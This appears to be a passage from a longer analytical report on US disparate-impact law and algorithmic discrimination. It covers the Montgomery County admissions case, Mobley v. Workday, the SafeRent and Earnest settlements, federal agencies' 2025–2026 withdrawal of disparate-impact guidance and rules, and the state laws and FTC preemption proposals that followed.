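
### The Montgomery County case

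The challenge to Montgomery County's middle school admissions, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October 2026, concerns neutral rules that allegedly have a racial purpose. The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks whether challengers must show that such a rule had a disparate impact on their group before a court may consider evidence of intent.

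The dispute began after consultants reported in 2016 that Black and Hispanic students were underrepresented in the schools' programmes. The district started comparing students with others from schools with similar poverty levels. According to the parents, the Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. During the pandemic the district moved to a lottery for students who scored at or above the 85th percentile among students at similar schools. By the parents' calculations, children at the richest schools needed a maths score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the science lottery, while children at the poorest schools needed a score at the 60th.

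The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still received at least their share of places, measured against the applicant pool. Balingit reports the parents' objection that under this rule a government "can set specific racial targets, hit them" and escape any inquiry into its motives. The parents say that two federal appeals courts require challengers to show that a group received less than its share, and two do not.

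The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes a race-blind lottery the district adopted because it could not safely hold its usual exam in person. The board adds that the trial judge also found no plausible evidence of discriminatory intent behind the lottery, so the parents would lose however the Court answered the question before it.

Suppose our employer is a city government that switches to the retrained program to narrow the gap. Group A's share of the passes falls from 62.5% to 55.2%, still above its 50% share of applicants. Under the rule the lower courts applied, group A's rejected applicants could not bring an equal protection claim. If the parents win, those applicants could go on to argue about the city's purpose, and the developer's reasons for retraining would become important evidence. Public bodies would then want to record how each change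 made the program more accurate or more relevant to the job.

A private employer would be less directly affected, because the Equal Protection Clause applies only to government. Title VII already lets an individual sue over disparate treatment without showing that a whole group did badly. The firefighters in *Ricci* won even though white candidates had outperformed everyone else.

The question before the Court also assumes that the policy had a discriminatory purpose. It does not cover whether wanting a smaller racial gap is such a purpose, an issue that matters far more to developers. Justice Samuel Alito argued in 2024, when the Court declined a similar case from Virginia, that a neutral admissions policy may be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to change a school's racial composition. If a majority now agreed, a public employer could face strict scrutiny for dropping a weak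 feature or choosing a fairer model, and private employers would expect the same reasoning in Title VII cases. A narrower ruling, about how to measure harm or about the pandemic, would leave the issue unresolved.

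## Can people harmed by an AI system find out, sue and win?

Disparate-impact liability can change how companies build or buy software only if they expect somebody to sue with a fair chance of winning. Applicants, tenants and borrowers have challenged several predictive models, and some have won money or changes to the software in settlements. But no US court appears to have ruled after a trial that a predictive model had an unlawful disparate impact. The most closely watched case, *Mobley v. Workday*, has lasted almost four years without a ruling on whether the software discriminates.

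### Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. The trade publication HR Dive reports that he inferred a program was involved because the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that the software could have treated Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on his résumé, as a sign of his race.

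A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about one in 2,700. If he was applying for competitive jobs with one offer for every 50 applications, the probability would be 13%. With so many applicants, many people would have a record like his even without discrimination. His record also cannot show how the software treats Black or older applicants as a group.

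Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he had not adequately alleged that the law covered Workday, or that a specific employment practice had caused a disparity. Lin let him file again, and his second complaint named algorithmic screening as the practice and detailed his rejections, some of which came within an hour of his application.

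### Workday as the employers' agent

Title VII covers a software developer only if it counts as an employer's agent or an employment agency. In a brief supporting Mobley, the EEOC argued, among other things, that Workday was an employment agency because its software rejected or advanced candidates before referring them to employers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Before a hearing in May 2024, Lin asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know about such a filter could say that it had never intended to discriminate. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* says Lin's questions suggested she was concerned about leaving vendors outside the law.

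In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment-agency theory and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, but she held that Workday could be liable as an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated a traditional function of theirs, rejecting applicants at the screening stage, to Workday's software. A company that takes over such a function is the employer's agent. Otherwise, Lin reasoned, employers could "escape liability" by saying they had handed hiring to artificial intelligence, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

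Seyfarth points out that Lin distinguished Workday from the makers of spreadsheets and email programs, to which employers have not delegated responsibility. The distinction is open to argument, since a program that rejects everyone without a licence on the employer's instructions is close to a spreadsheet, while one that grades how well each applicant fits the job is closer to a recruiter. Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not decide which description fits Workday's software.

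### The age claims

On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other people with similar age claims. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, each person has to opt in to the case, which is called a collective action. The group covers people aged 40 or over who applied for jobs through Workday's platform from September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that plaintiffs need only make plausible, substantial allegations at this stage, because the only consequence is that potential members are notified. The court looks at the evidence later and can then break up the group.

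Workday answered that the group had no members because its software does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" an applicant's likely success. Lin compared this with the company's website, which advertised AI "job recommendations". She also pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well a résumé matches a job posting as strong, good, fair or low. In her view, software can take part in a hiring decision without automatically rejecting anyone.

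Workday's better objection was that its customers use the software in different ways. Suppose a feature gives a high rating to 30% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones. The whole gap carries over to interviews at an employer that interviews only people with high ratings, and none of it does at an employer whose recruiters ignore the ratings. Lin held that applicants to both companies could still join, because they all complained of having to compete on unequal terms and because the question of whether the feature disadvantages older people has the same answer for everyone. That is a reasonable basis for sending a notice, but at a trial, applicants whose recruiters ignored the ratings would struggle to show that the software harmed them.

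The company also warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) suggested the collective could be one of the largest ever certified. In July 2025 Lin extended it to people assessed by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. In December she approved a plan for the notices.

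More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. If 100 million were eligible, that would be about one in 6,700. Their claims also depend on a disputed reading of the federal age discrimination law. Courts elsewhere have held that it does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected Workday's version of that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, but an appeals court could disagree.

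### Who holds the evidence

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need many applicants' records, including their ratings and outcomes. They asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this result almost entirely to Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its content. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties, some of which told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

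She also denied the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered it protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to run some tests of their own, but they cannot see the results of Workday's.

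Less than a month after this ruling, Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Beeler had held that a company does not give up the privilege just by mentioning its tests outside the lawsuit. Workday can therefore cite the tests in public while keeping the results from the people suing it.

Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. Some companies may test more thoroughly if plaintiffs cannot use the results against them. But the privileged files may also hold the applicants' best evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. Beeler relied partly on Workday not having submitted the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to submit it could weaken the privilege.

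Beeler did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicants' records because they cover Workday's employees, not the people its software rated.

### The California ruling

In June 2026 Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even though some live in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on allegations that Workday designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. A week earlier, according to Law360, she had called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world.

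In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an agent is directly liable under this law for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove first that each of Workday's customers broke the law. The state claims would also not automatically fail if the US Supreme Court narrowed Title VII.

Lin allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring software can reject people for taking medical leave or for having a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. The EEOC had warned about this kind of screening in 2022. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, along with a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so she did not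 decide whether either had merit.

### Workday's attempt to break up the case

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition, even people who have never heard of the case, so it could be far larger than the age collective. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this.

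Workday filed two responses on 10 November. One opposes the class, which would cover claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective. The table lists Workday's main arguments, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), alongside the answers that the plaintiffs or the court had already given.

| Workday's argument | Answer so far | Evidence that would help decide it |
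|---|---|---|
| It "made none of the decisions"; recruiters did | The software took part by rating applicants | How often recruiters rejected low-rated people unread |
| Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data | Lin left differences between products for this later stage | A separate analysis of each feature |
| Each customer switches the features on and configures them | All applicants had to compete on unequal terms | Each employer's settings and results |
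| Nothing shows that the software scored most of the 15,000 | Lin allowed notices before anyone had established this | The rating, if any, for each application |

Workday also compares employers that used the features with those that did not. In their declarations, members describe applying to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. If the features caused the rejections, one might expect members to do better with employers that had left the features off. But people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will report many rejections, so the comparison is weak evidence about applicants in general. A better test would look at all applicants to an employer and check whether older people's share of interviews fell after the employer switched a feature on.

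That test requires applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include them. It says the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the age claim still has a serious gap after more than three years of litigation. When an employer does not record ages, an expert has to estimate them from clues such as graduation dates. Employers often have good reasons not to record ages. iTutorGroup, for instance, agreed to stop asking for dates of birth after its software rejected older tutors.

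Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims separately. If she keeps it together or certifies a class, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that the software had an unequal effect. So far they have established that Workday can be sued but have not proved discrimination. The case has led lawyers to advise employers to negotiate rights to scoring data and test results, but no ruling has required Workday to change its software.

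### What SafeRent and Earnest agreed to change

*Louis v. SafeRent* was about a score that landlords used to choose tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent score. She and other applicants alleged that the scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic people with vouchers.

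They objected particularly that the score ignored housing vouchers. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month and a voucher covers $1,500. The landlord can count on three-quarters of the rent whatever the tenant's credit history, so a score based on credit history that ignores the voucher will exaggerate the risk. An unequal effect would then be hard to justify, because a score that counted the voucher would serve the landlord better.

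In 2023 a federal judge let the main housing claims go forward and rejected SafeRent's argument that only landlords make housing decisions. The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score for them. A court would have required similar evidence that the score worked if the plaintiffs had proved a disparity. SafeRent denied breaking the law, and the plaintiffs never had to prove that it had, but the settlement changed the product for people who had not joined the lawsuit.

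In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest over a model for approving and pricing student loans. The state alleged that the model used the default rate among former students of an applicant's college, so two people with the same income and debts could get different results if they had attended different colleges. The state said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for disparate impact and of automatically rejecting some applicants because of their immigration status. The immigration rule was a simple filter, which raises different legal questions from the model.

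Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models, adopt written policies for overseeing them and report to the state. No court decided whether the college default rate was a justified predictor. State investigators had an advantage that Mobley lacked, because an attorney general can demand a company's documents before filing a lawsuit.

### Few cases and fewer judgments

In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), Chien, Zink and Chen looked for American cases alleging discrimination by a real algorithm. They searched two legal databases through May 2025 and found 88 results, many of which mentioned algorithms or discrimination only in passing. After also searching the web more broadly, they chose 15 actions to study.

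The count is incomplete because legal databases miss many trial-court cases and agency proceedings, and the researchers left out some cases that merely asserted discrimination. They also included complaints that outside groups had filed with regulators, so 15 overstates the number of lawsuits in the sample. Still, 15 is small compared with the EEOC's ordinary workload. The agency received 88,531 charges of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year and filed 111 lawsuits, about one for every 800 charges.

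Six of the examples that Chien and colleagues describe had ended in settlements. Four were cases against SafeRent, Meta, iTutorGroup and Rite Aid. In the fifth, the insurer Allstate settled claims that its credit scoring led minority customers to pay unfairly high premiums. People in New York prisons brought the sixth, alleging that the parole board's use of COMPAS gave too little weight to how much young offenders had matured. Federal agencies brought three of the six.

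A related housing case did go to trial. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic over software that flagged applicants' criminal records for landlords, and in 2023 a federal judge ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their fair housing claim against the company. The software compared records with categories the landlord had selected, so it was closer to a filter than a trained model. The landlord's control over those categories helped CoreLogic's defense, and Workday now makes much the same argument about its own customers.

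Settlements can bring relief years earlier than a judgment, and SafeRent's included more than a payment. But settlements leave other companies unsure what the law requires. No court has told a developer how large a gap is too large for its model, or what kind of validation would justify one.

### Finding out and paying for proof

Tenants are usually more likely than job applicants to discover that software scored them. Under federal credit-reporting law, a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report must say so and name the company that supplied it. A job applicant may receive only a standard email, as the first four people to join Mobley's age claim say they did. Workday argued that the people who could join that claim would also be hard to identify. Lin thought this difficulty could probably be overcome, and said she could consider notices on social media or through Workday's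 platform if targeted notices proved impossible.

An applicant who suspects the software has to name a specific practice before seeing how it works. Mobley's first complaint failed partly because it did not name one. His case now concerns Candidate Skills Match and two features from HiredScore, one that rates applications and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Title VII makes an exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated, but the exception will help less if Workday can show that customers switch each feature on separately.

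Even a plaintiff with the right data may not know which applicants belong to which group. Chien and colleagues list five problems that researchers could help solve, including missing information about protected traits and barriers to getting information from companies. They say enforcement agencies also struggle to obtain data and computing power and to develop methods that will stand up in court.

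Missing records can hurt the employer instead. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on whether its hiring practices affect groups unequally, a plaintiff or an agency may infer that the effects were unequal. This could help applicants when an employer has deleted its software's ratings. But the inference is based on the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw.

Suing over an AI system can cost more than one person could recover. If an expert charges $200,000 to analyse a model and each applicant could recover $5,000 in lost pay, forty applicants would have to win to cover the expert's fee. Title VII allows a court to make the losing employer pay the winner's legal costs, including expert fees, but the plaintiffs' lawyers usually have to advance the money and may never get it back. In the SafeRent settlement, about $1.1 million of the $2.3 million went to the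 lawyers.

Large cases also need lawyers with enough staff and experience to run them. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that the lawyers for the proposed class had been "asleep at the wheel" (Elletson, *Judge Questions If Workers' Attys Can Handle AI Bias Class*, 2026). The lawyers denied causing unreasonable delays. They told the court that the AARP Foundation, a charity that represents older people, and other lawyers were in "serious discussions" about joining them (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel*, 2026). Lin can certify a class only if she finds that its lawyers can represent it adequately, so applicants with a strong claim could lose the chance to sue together because their lawyers lack resources.

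## Can agency guidance govern for long?

When the EEOC filed its brief supporting Derek Mobley in 2024, its website still had documents on how Title VII and disability law applied to hiring software. By September 2026, when his lawyers asked for a class action, the EEOC had removed those documents and closed the charges that rested only on disparate impact, although Title VII had not changed.

### What guidance offers and what it lacks

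Guidance is quick to issue and easy to revise when technology changes. It also warns companies before anyone sues them. The EEOC files roughly a hundred lawsuits a year, so its advice about chatbots and employment gaps can reach many more employers than its lawsuits do.

Agencies can issue guidance quickly largely because they can skip public comment, and they can withdraw it just as easily. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Labor Department could reverse its interpretation of an overtime regulation without inviting comments, because it had not needed comments to adopt the original interpretation.

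Making guidance more precise increases the risk that a court will treat it as a binding rule. In 2012 the EEOC advised employers against blanket bans on hiring people with criminal records. Texas sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court held that the guidance was effectively a binding rule, which the EEOC had no power to make under Title VII. An agency without that power has to be specific enough to help employers without appearing to give them orders. Kelley and Rogers think the EEOC's guidance on AI was not specific enough to help.

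Title VII gives employers a defence if they follow a formal written EEOC interpretation in good faith, even if the EEOC later rescinds the interpretation or a court rejects it. The EEOC wrote its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action with this defence in mind. Its documents on hiring software lacked the necessary formal status, so even an employer that followed every suggestion in them could not use the defence.

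Some guidance has still lasted for decades.

| EEOC document | Issued | Withdrawn | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures | 1978 | Withdrawal planned | 48 years so far |
| Affirmative action guidelines | 1979 | July 2026 | 47 years |
| Criminal records guidance | April 2012 | October 2026 | 14 years |
| Title VII and hiring software | May 2023 | January 2025 | 20 months |

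Four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines together, courts cited them, employers built their testing around them, and presidents of both parties left them in place. The software documents had none of this support. When Burrows issued them in May 2022 and May 2023, Democrats did not have a majority on the commission, so she could not count on winning a vote. Technical assistance did not require a vote to issue or to take down.

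The EEOC's harassment guidance was harder to remove because the agency's members had approved it by a vote in 2024. President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in January 2025, which left the EEOC without a quorum. As JD Supra's *EEOC Moves to Rescind Workplace Harassment Guidance* (2026) explains, the agency could not rescind the guidance until a new appointment restored the quorum in October. Even then, it skipped public comment.

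### How much weight courts give an agency's view

The usual test comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent on the premises in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that judges did not have to follow him but could learn from his experience. The weight his views deserved depended on how carefully he had considered the question, how sound his reasoning was and whether he had been consistent.

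EEOC guidance has sometimes done badly under this test. In *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015), the Supreme Court gave little weight to the agency's guidance on pregnant workers, partly because the EEOC had issued it after the justices agreed to hear the case. The 2023 document on hiring software would probably do badly too, since the EEOC published it without a vote or public comment and removed it within two years. The statute alone makes a persuasive case for the document's basic claim that Title VII covers selection by algorithm, but the warning about fairer algorithms that a developer considered and rejected depended much more on the EEOC's authority.

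*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) mainly affected regulations. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves, though they may still consult the agency's view under *Skidmore*. The EEOC lost little deference in hiring cases, because informal guidance had rarely qualified for *Chevron* and the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting (EEOC, 2026).

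*Loper Bright* creates a problem for both sides of the dispute over disparate impact in credit. The Court considered an agency's interpretation most useful when the agency adopted it soon after the statute and kept to it. By that measure, the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading, which allowed disparate-impact claims, deserves more respect than the CFPB's 2026 reading, which rejects them. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* dismisses the older reading on the ground that *Loper Bright* makes agencies' opinions "of little value", but that reasoning applies equally to the FTC's own opinion. Opponents of disparate impact in credit will have to win on their textual argument, which is a good one.

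A second ruling, in June 2026, made it easier for a president to change an agency's views. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the Supreme Court held that the president may remove FTC commissioners over policy differences. Commissioners have staggered seven-year terms, so a new president often had to wait for a majority but can now remove opponents immediately.

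*Trump v. Slaughter* also affected the EEOC. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Jocelyn Samuels, one of the Democrats Trump had removed from the commission, dropped her lawsuit after the decision. Companies should now expect a commission's guidance to last about as long as the president who appointed its majority stays in office, although the ruling does not change how judges weigh guidance.

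### The federal reversal

The agencies have used everything from website deletions to full regulations, and several of the changes are still only proposals.

| Date | Action | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | EEOC removes its AI documents | Website deletion | Done |
| May 2025 | CFPB withdraws 67 guidance documents, including its circulars on credit denials | Notice | Done |
| September 2025 | EEOC closes charges based only on disparate impact | Internal instruction | Done |
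| December 2025 | Justice Department deletes disparate impact from its Title VI rules | Final regulation | In force |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes to remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act | Proposed regulation | Still pending in August |
| April 2026 | CFPB rejects disparate impact in credit | Final regulation | In force since 21 July |
| July 2026 | EEOC proposes to end annual workforce reports | Proposed regulation | Comments closed 24 August |
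| 7 August 2026 | FTC gives up disparate-impact claims | Policy statement | In effect, not binding |
| August 2026 | HUD proposes to delete disparate impact from its Title VI rules | Proposed regulation | Comments closed 9 October |
| October 2026 | EEOC sends withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines for White House review | Draft final rule | Not yet published, it appears |
| 28 October 2026 | EEOC rescinds its criminal records guidance | Vote | Effective immediately |

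Closing the charges may be the hardest step to undo. People whose charges the EEOC closed could still sue, but under Title VII they normally have only 90 days after receiving notice of that right. A later commission could quickly put the AI documents back online, but it could not reopen the filing window for people who missed it because they couldn't find a lawyer.

Agencies can repeal regulations quickly too, as the Justice Department's rule shows. The department repealed decades-old provisions without first inviting comments because it relied on an exemption for rules about federal grants. HUD has instead taken public comment on its repeal. Even if HUD completes it, courts will still have to apply the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

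The EEOC's July proposal to end employers' workforce reports would remove a source of evidence. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report how many people of each sex, race and ethnicity they employ in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission voted 2 to 1 for the proposal, and held a public hearing on 11 August (EEOC, 2026). The agency estimates the burden of reporting at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

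EEOC chair Andrea Lucas also argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat left on the commission, accused her colleagues of "kneecapping" the commission's "ability to protect workers".

The reports count employees rather than applicants, so they could not show how our résumé program treated the people it rejected. But they could help the EEOC notice a company whose hiring changed after it bought such a program, and the agency has used them to choose what to investigate. If the reports ended, New York City might also have to rewrite part of its audit law, which uses the federal reporting rule to define the groups an auditor must compare.

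The plan for the Uniform Guidelines has two parts. The draft that Law360 reported on would withdraw the EEOC's interpretation, including the four-fifths rule. The EEOC also plans to repeal the duty to keep records on how selection methods affect each group, but it has to take public comments on that repeal. The EEOC says withdrawing the interpretation would not change how the other agencies apply the guidelines.

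### The FTC's August statement

The FTC said on 7 August that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law or treat discrimination of any kind as an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally.

Its argument about Section 5 is strong. Laws against discrimination normally name the activity they cover and the traits they protect, and many set out exceptions or defences. Section 5 does none of this and prohibits unfair practices across most of the economy, so reading discrimination into it would give the FTC a broader civil rights law than any that Congress has deliberately passed. Chairman Andrew Ferguson has mocked the idea that Congress enacted such a law in 1938 and nobody noticed until 2022.

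The FTC also recounts how its earlier majority avoided testing the theory. In March 2022 the commissioners deadlocked over including the unfairness claim in a settlement with the car dealer Napleton. A new Democratic majority included it in the Passport settlement that October and in one with another dealer, Coulter, in August 2024. The next day the FTC filed a complaint against Asbury, a dealer that had refused to settle, but left the unfairness claim out. Ferguson considered the facts substantively identical and inferred that the majority did not want a judge to examine the claim.

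That inference is reasonable, though lawyers often leave their riskiest claim out of a contested case. Either way, no court ruling protected the theory when its supporters lost control of the agency. Critics on the commission also pointed out that the same complaints already alleged credit discrimination and that the added unfairness claims brought customers no further relief.

The FTC is less convincing about measurement. It objects to estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses, which critics say produces high error rates for minorities. Such errors are a good reason to treat the estimates cautiously, but without estimates, an agency often cannot tell whether a car lender charges one group more, because federal law generally stops lenders from asking borrowers their race outside mortgage lending. Refusing to use estimates would also make intentional discrimination harder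 to find.

The FTC then announced that it had modified "certain compliance-related obligations" in old settlements with Napleton, Passport and a person formerly associated with Coulter. American Banker identifies that person as Gregory DePaola, Coulter's general manager, and reports that the FTC will no longer monitor or enforce the three settlements, although money already paid cannot be challenged. Passport had agreed in 2022 to control the mark-ups on its car loans, so federal oversight of that commitment lasted less than four years.

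### What is left

Rejected job applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, and tenants can do so under the Fair Housing Act. The agencies' retreat matters much more in credit and under Title VI, where individuals have weaker rights to sue or none. The FTC also continues to enforce other laws when software makes mistakes. In July 2026, it announced a settlement with RentGrow under credit-reporting law over inaccurate tenant-screening reports.

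Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines could even hurt employers. The National Law Review points out that the guidelines supplied an accepted method for proving that a test relates to the job. An employer sued over our résumé program would still have to prove this, but without an agency's instructions on how. Courts may keep using the guidelines' principles because those principles draw on decades of research and case law.

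How safely a company can rely on the reversal depends on the document. The FTC states in a footnote that its August policy gives nobody any rights and does not bind the FTC. The CFPB's new regulation offers lenders more protection, because under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the CFPB later rescinds the rule or a court strikes it down. Someone refused a loan in 2026 generally has five years to sue, but the lender could raise this defence against a disparate-impact claim.

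Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) advises companies to keep testing their models for unequal results. The tests can reveal proxies for race, which matter in cases about intentional discrimination, and state officials can still bring disparate-impact claims under state law. If companies take this advice, some of the behaviour that federal guidance encouraged will outlast the guidance. But lawyers have an interest in recommending more compliance work, and nobody has yet shown how many companies follow this advice.

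### States take over

Several states have put similar ideas into binding law. California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, adopted regulations that took effect in October 2025. They apply existing state law to software that makes or helps make decisions about hiring and promotion. A company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent.

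Employers in California must also keep the data from these systems for four years. That could help people in Mobley's position, who need applicants' records to prove a disparity. The EEOC could only suggest that employers test for bias, while California's regulations make an employer's testing, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. The regulations do not require testing, but a recent and thorough test would give an employer useful evidence in court.

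New Jersey issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, the same month the EEOC removed its own. In December the state adopted disparate-impact regulations that cover jobs, housing, lending and other areas, whether or not software is involved. The Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI rules that same month.

Illinois and Connecticut turned to legislation, Illinois with House Bill 3773 and Connecticut with Senate Bill 5. The Illinois law, in force since January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected trait, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. American Banker reports that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have passed laws that expressly preserve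 disparate-impact liability.

These state laws are harder to remove than guidance on a federal web page, and the next president cannot repeal them. But they leave out people in states that have not passed them. California's law may reach further than most, since Judge Lin let applicants from other states use it against Workday.

### Washington's answer to the states

President Trump responded to state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and the Senate had already rejected a ban on state AI laws.

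The order also directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026). The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. This time the commission relied on Section 5's ban on deceptive practices, not its ban on unfair ones.

The FTC (2026) argued that people generally use AI to get accurate answers and predictions, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its system towards another goal, even when the company is trying to obey a state law against discrimination. Its main example was Colorado's AI act, which the legislature had recently rewritten. The FTC also argued that a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

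The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a company could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what it had done. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what customers expect.

The definition of accuracy matters a great deal for our résumé program. The retrained version narrows the gap between the groups and finds just as many suitable people, so it is hard to see what the developer has suppressed. The version that ignores employment gaps finds 14 fewer suitable people. If the developer advertised that version as the most accurate program available and did not disclose the change, the employer might have a fair complaint.

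Measuring accuracy against biased records creates a different problem. In the earlier example of managers who underrated good workers in group B, a developer who corrected the ratings would produce a model that predicted job performance more accurately, even though it matched the managers' opinions less closely. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely assuming that any attempt to reduce bias makes AI less accurate. The multiplicity research supports the center, although some changes that reduce disparities also reduce accuracy.

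### The ACLU's reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agrees that the government should not tell chatbot companies which opinions their products may express. Its comment to the FTC, *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), compares a developer's rules for a chatbot to a newspaper's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. But the ACLU regards a decision about whom to hire or house as conduct, even when software makes it. On this view, a state law against hiring discrimination regulates conduct, as a ban on outdoor fires does, and does not compel anyone to make a false statement.

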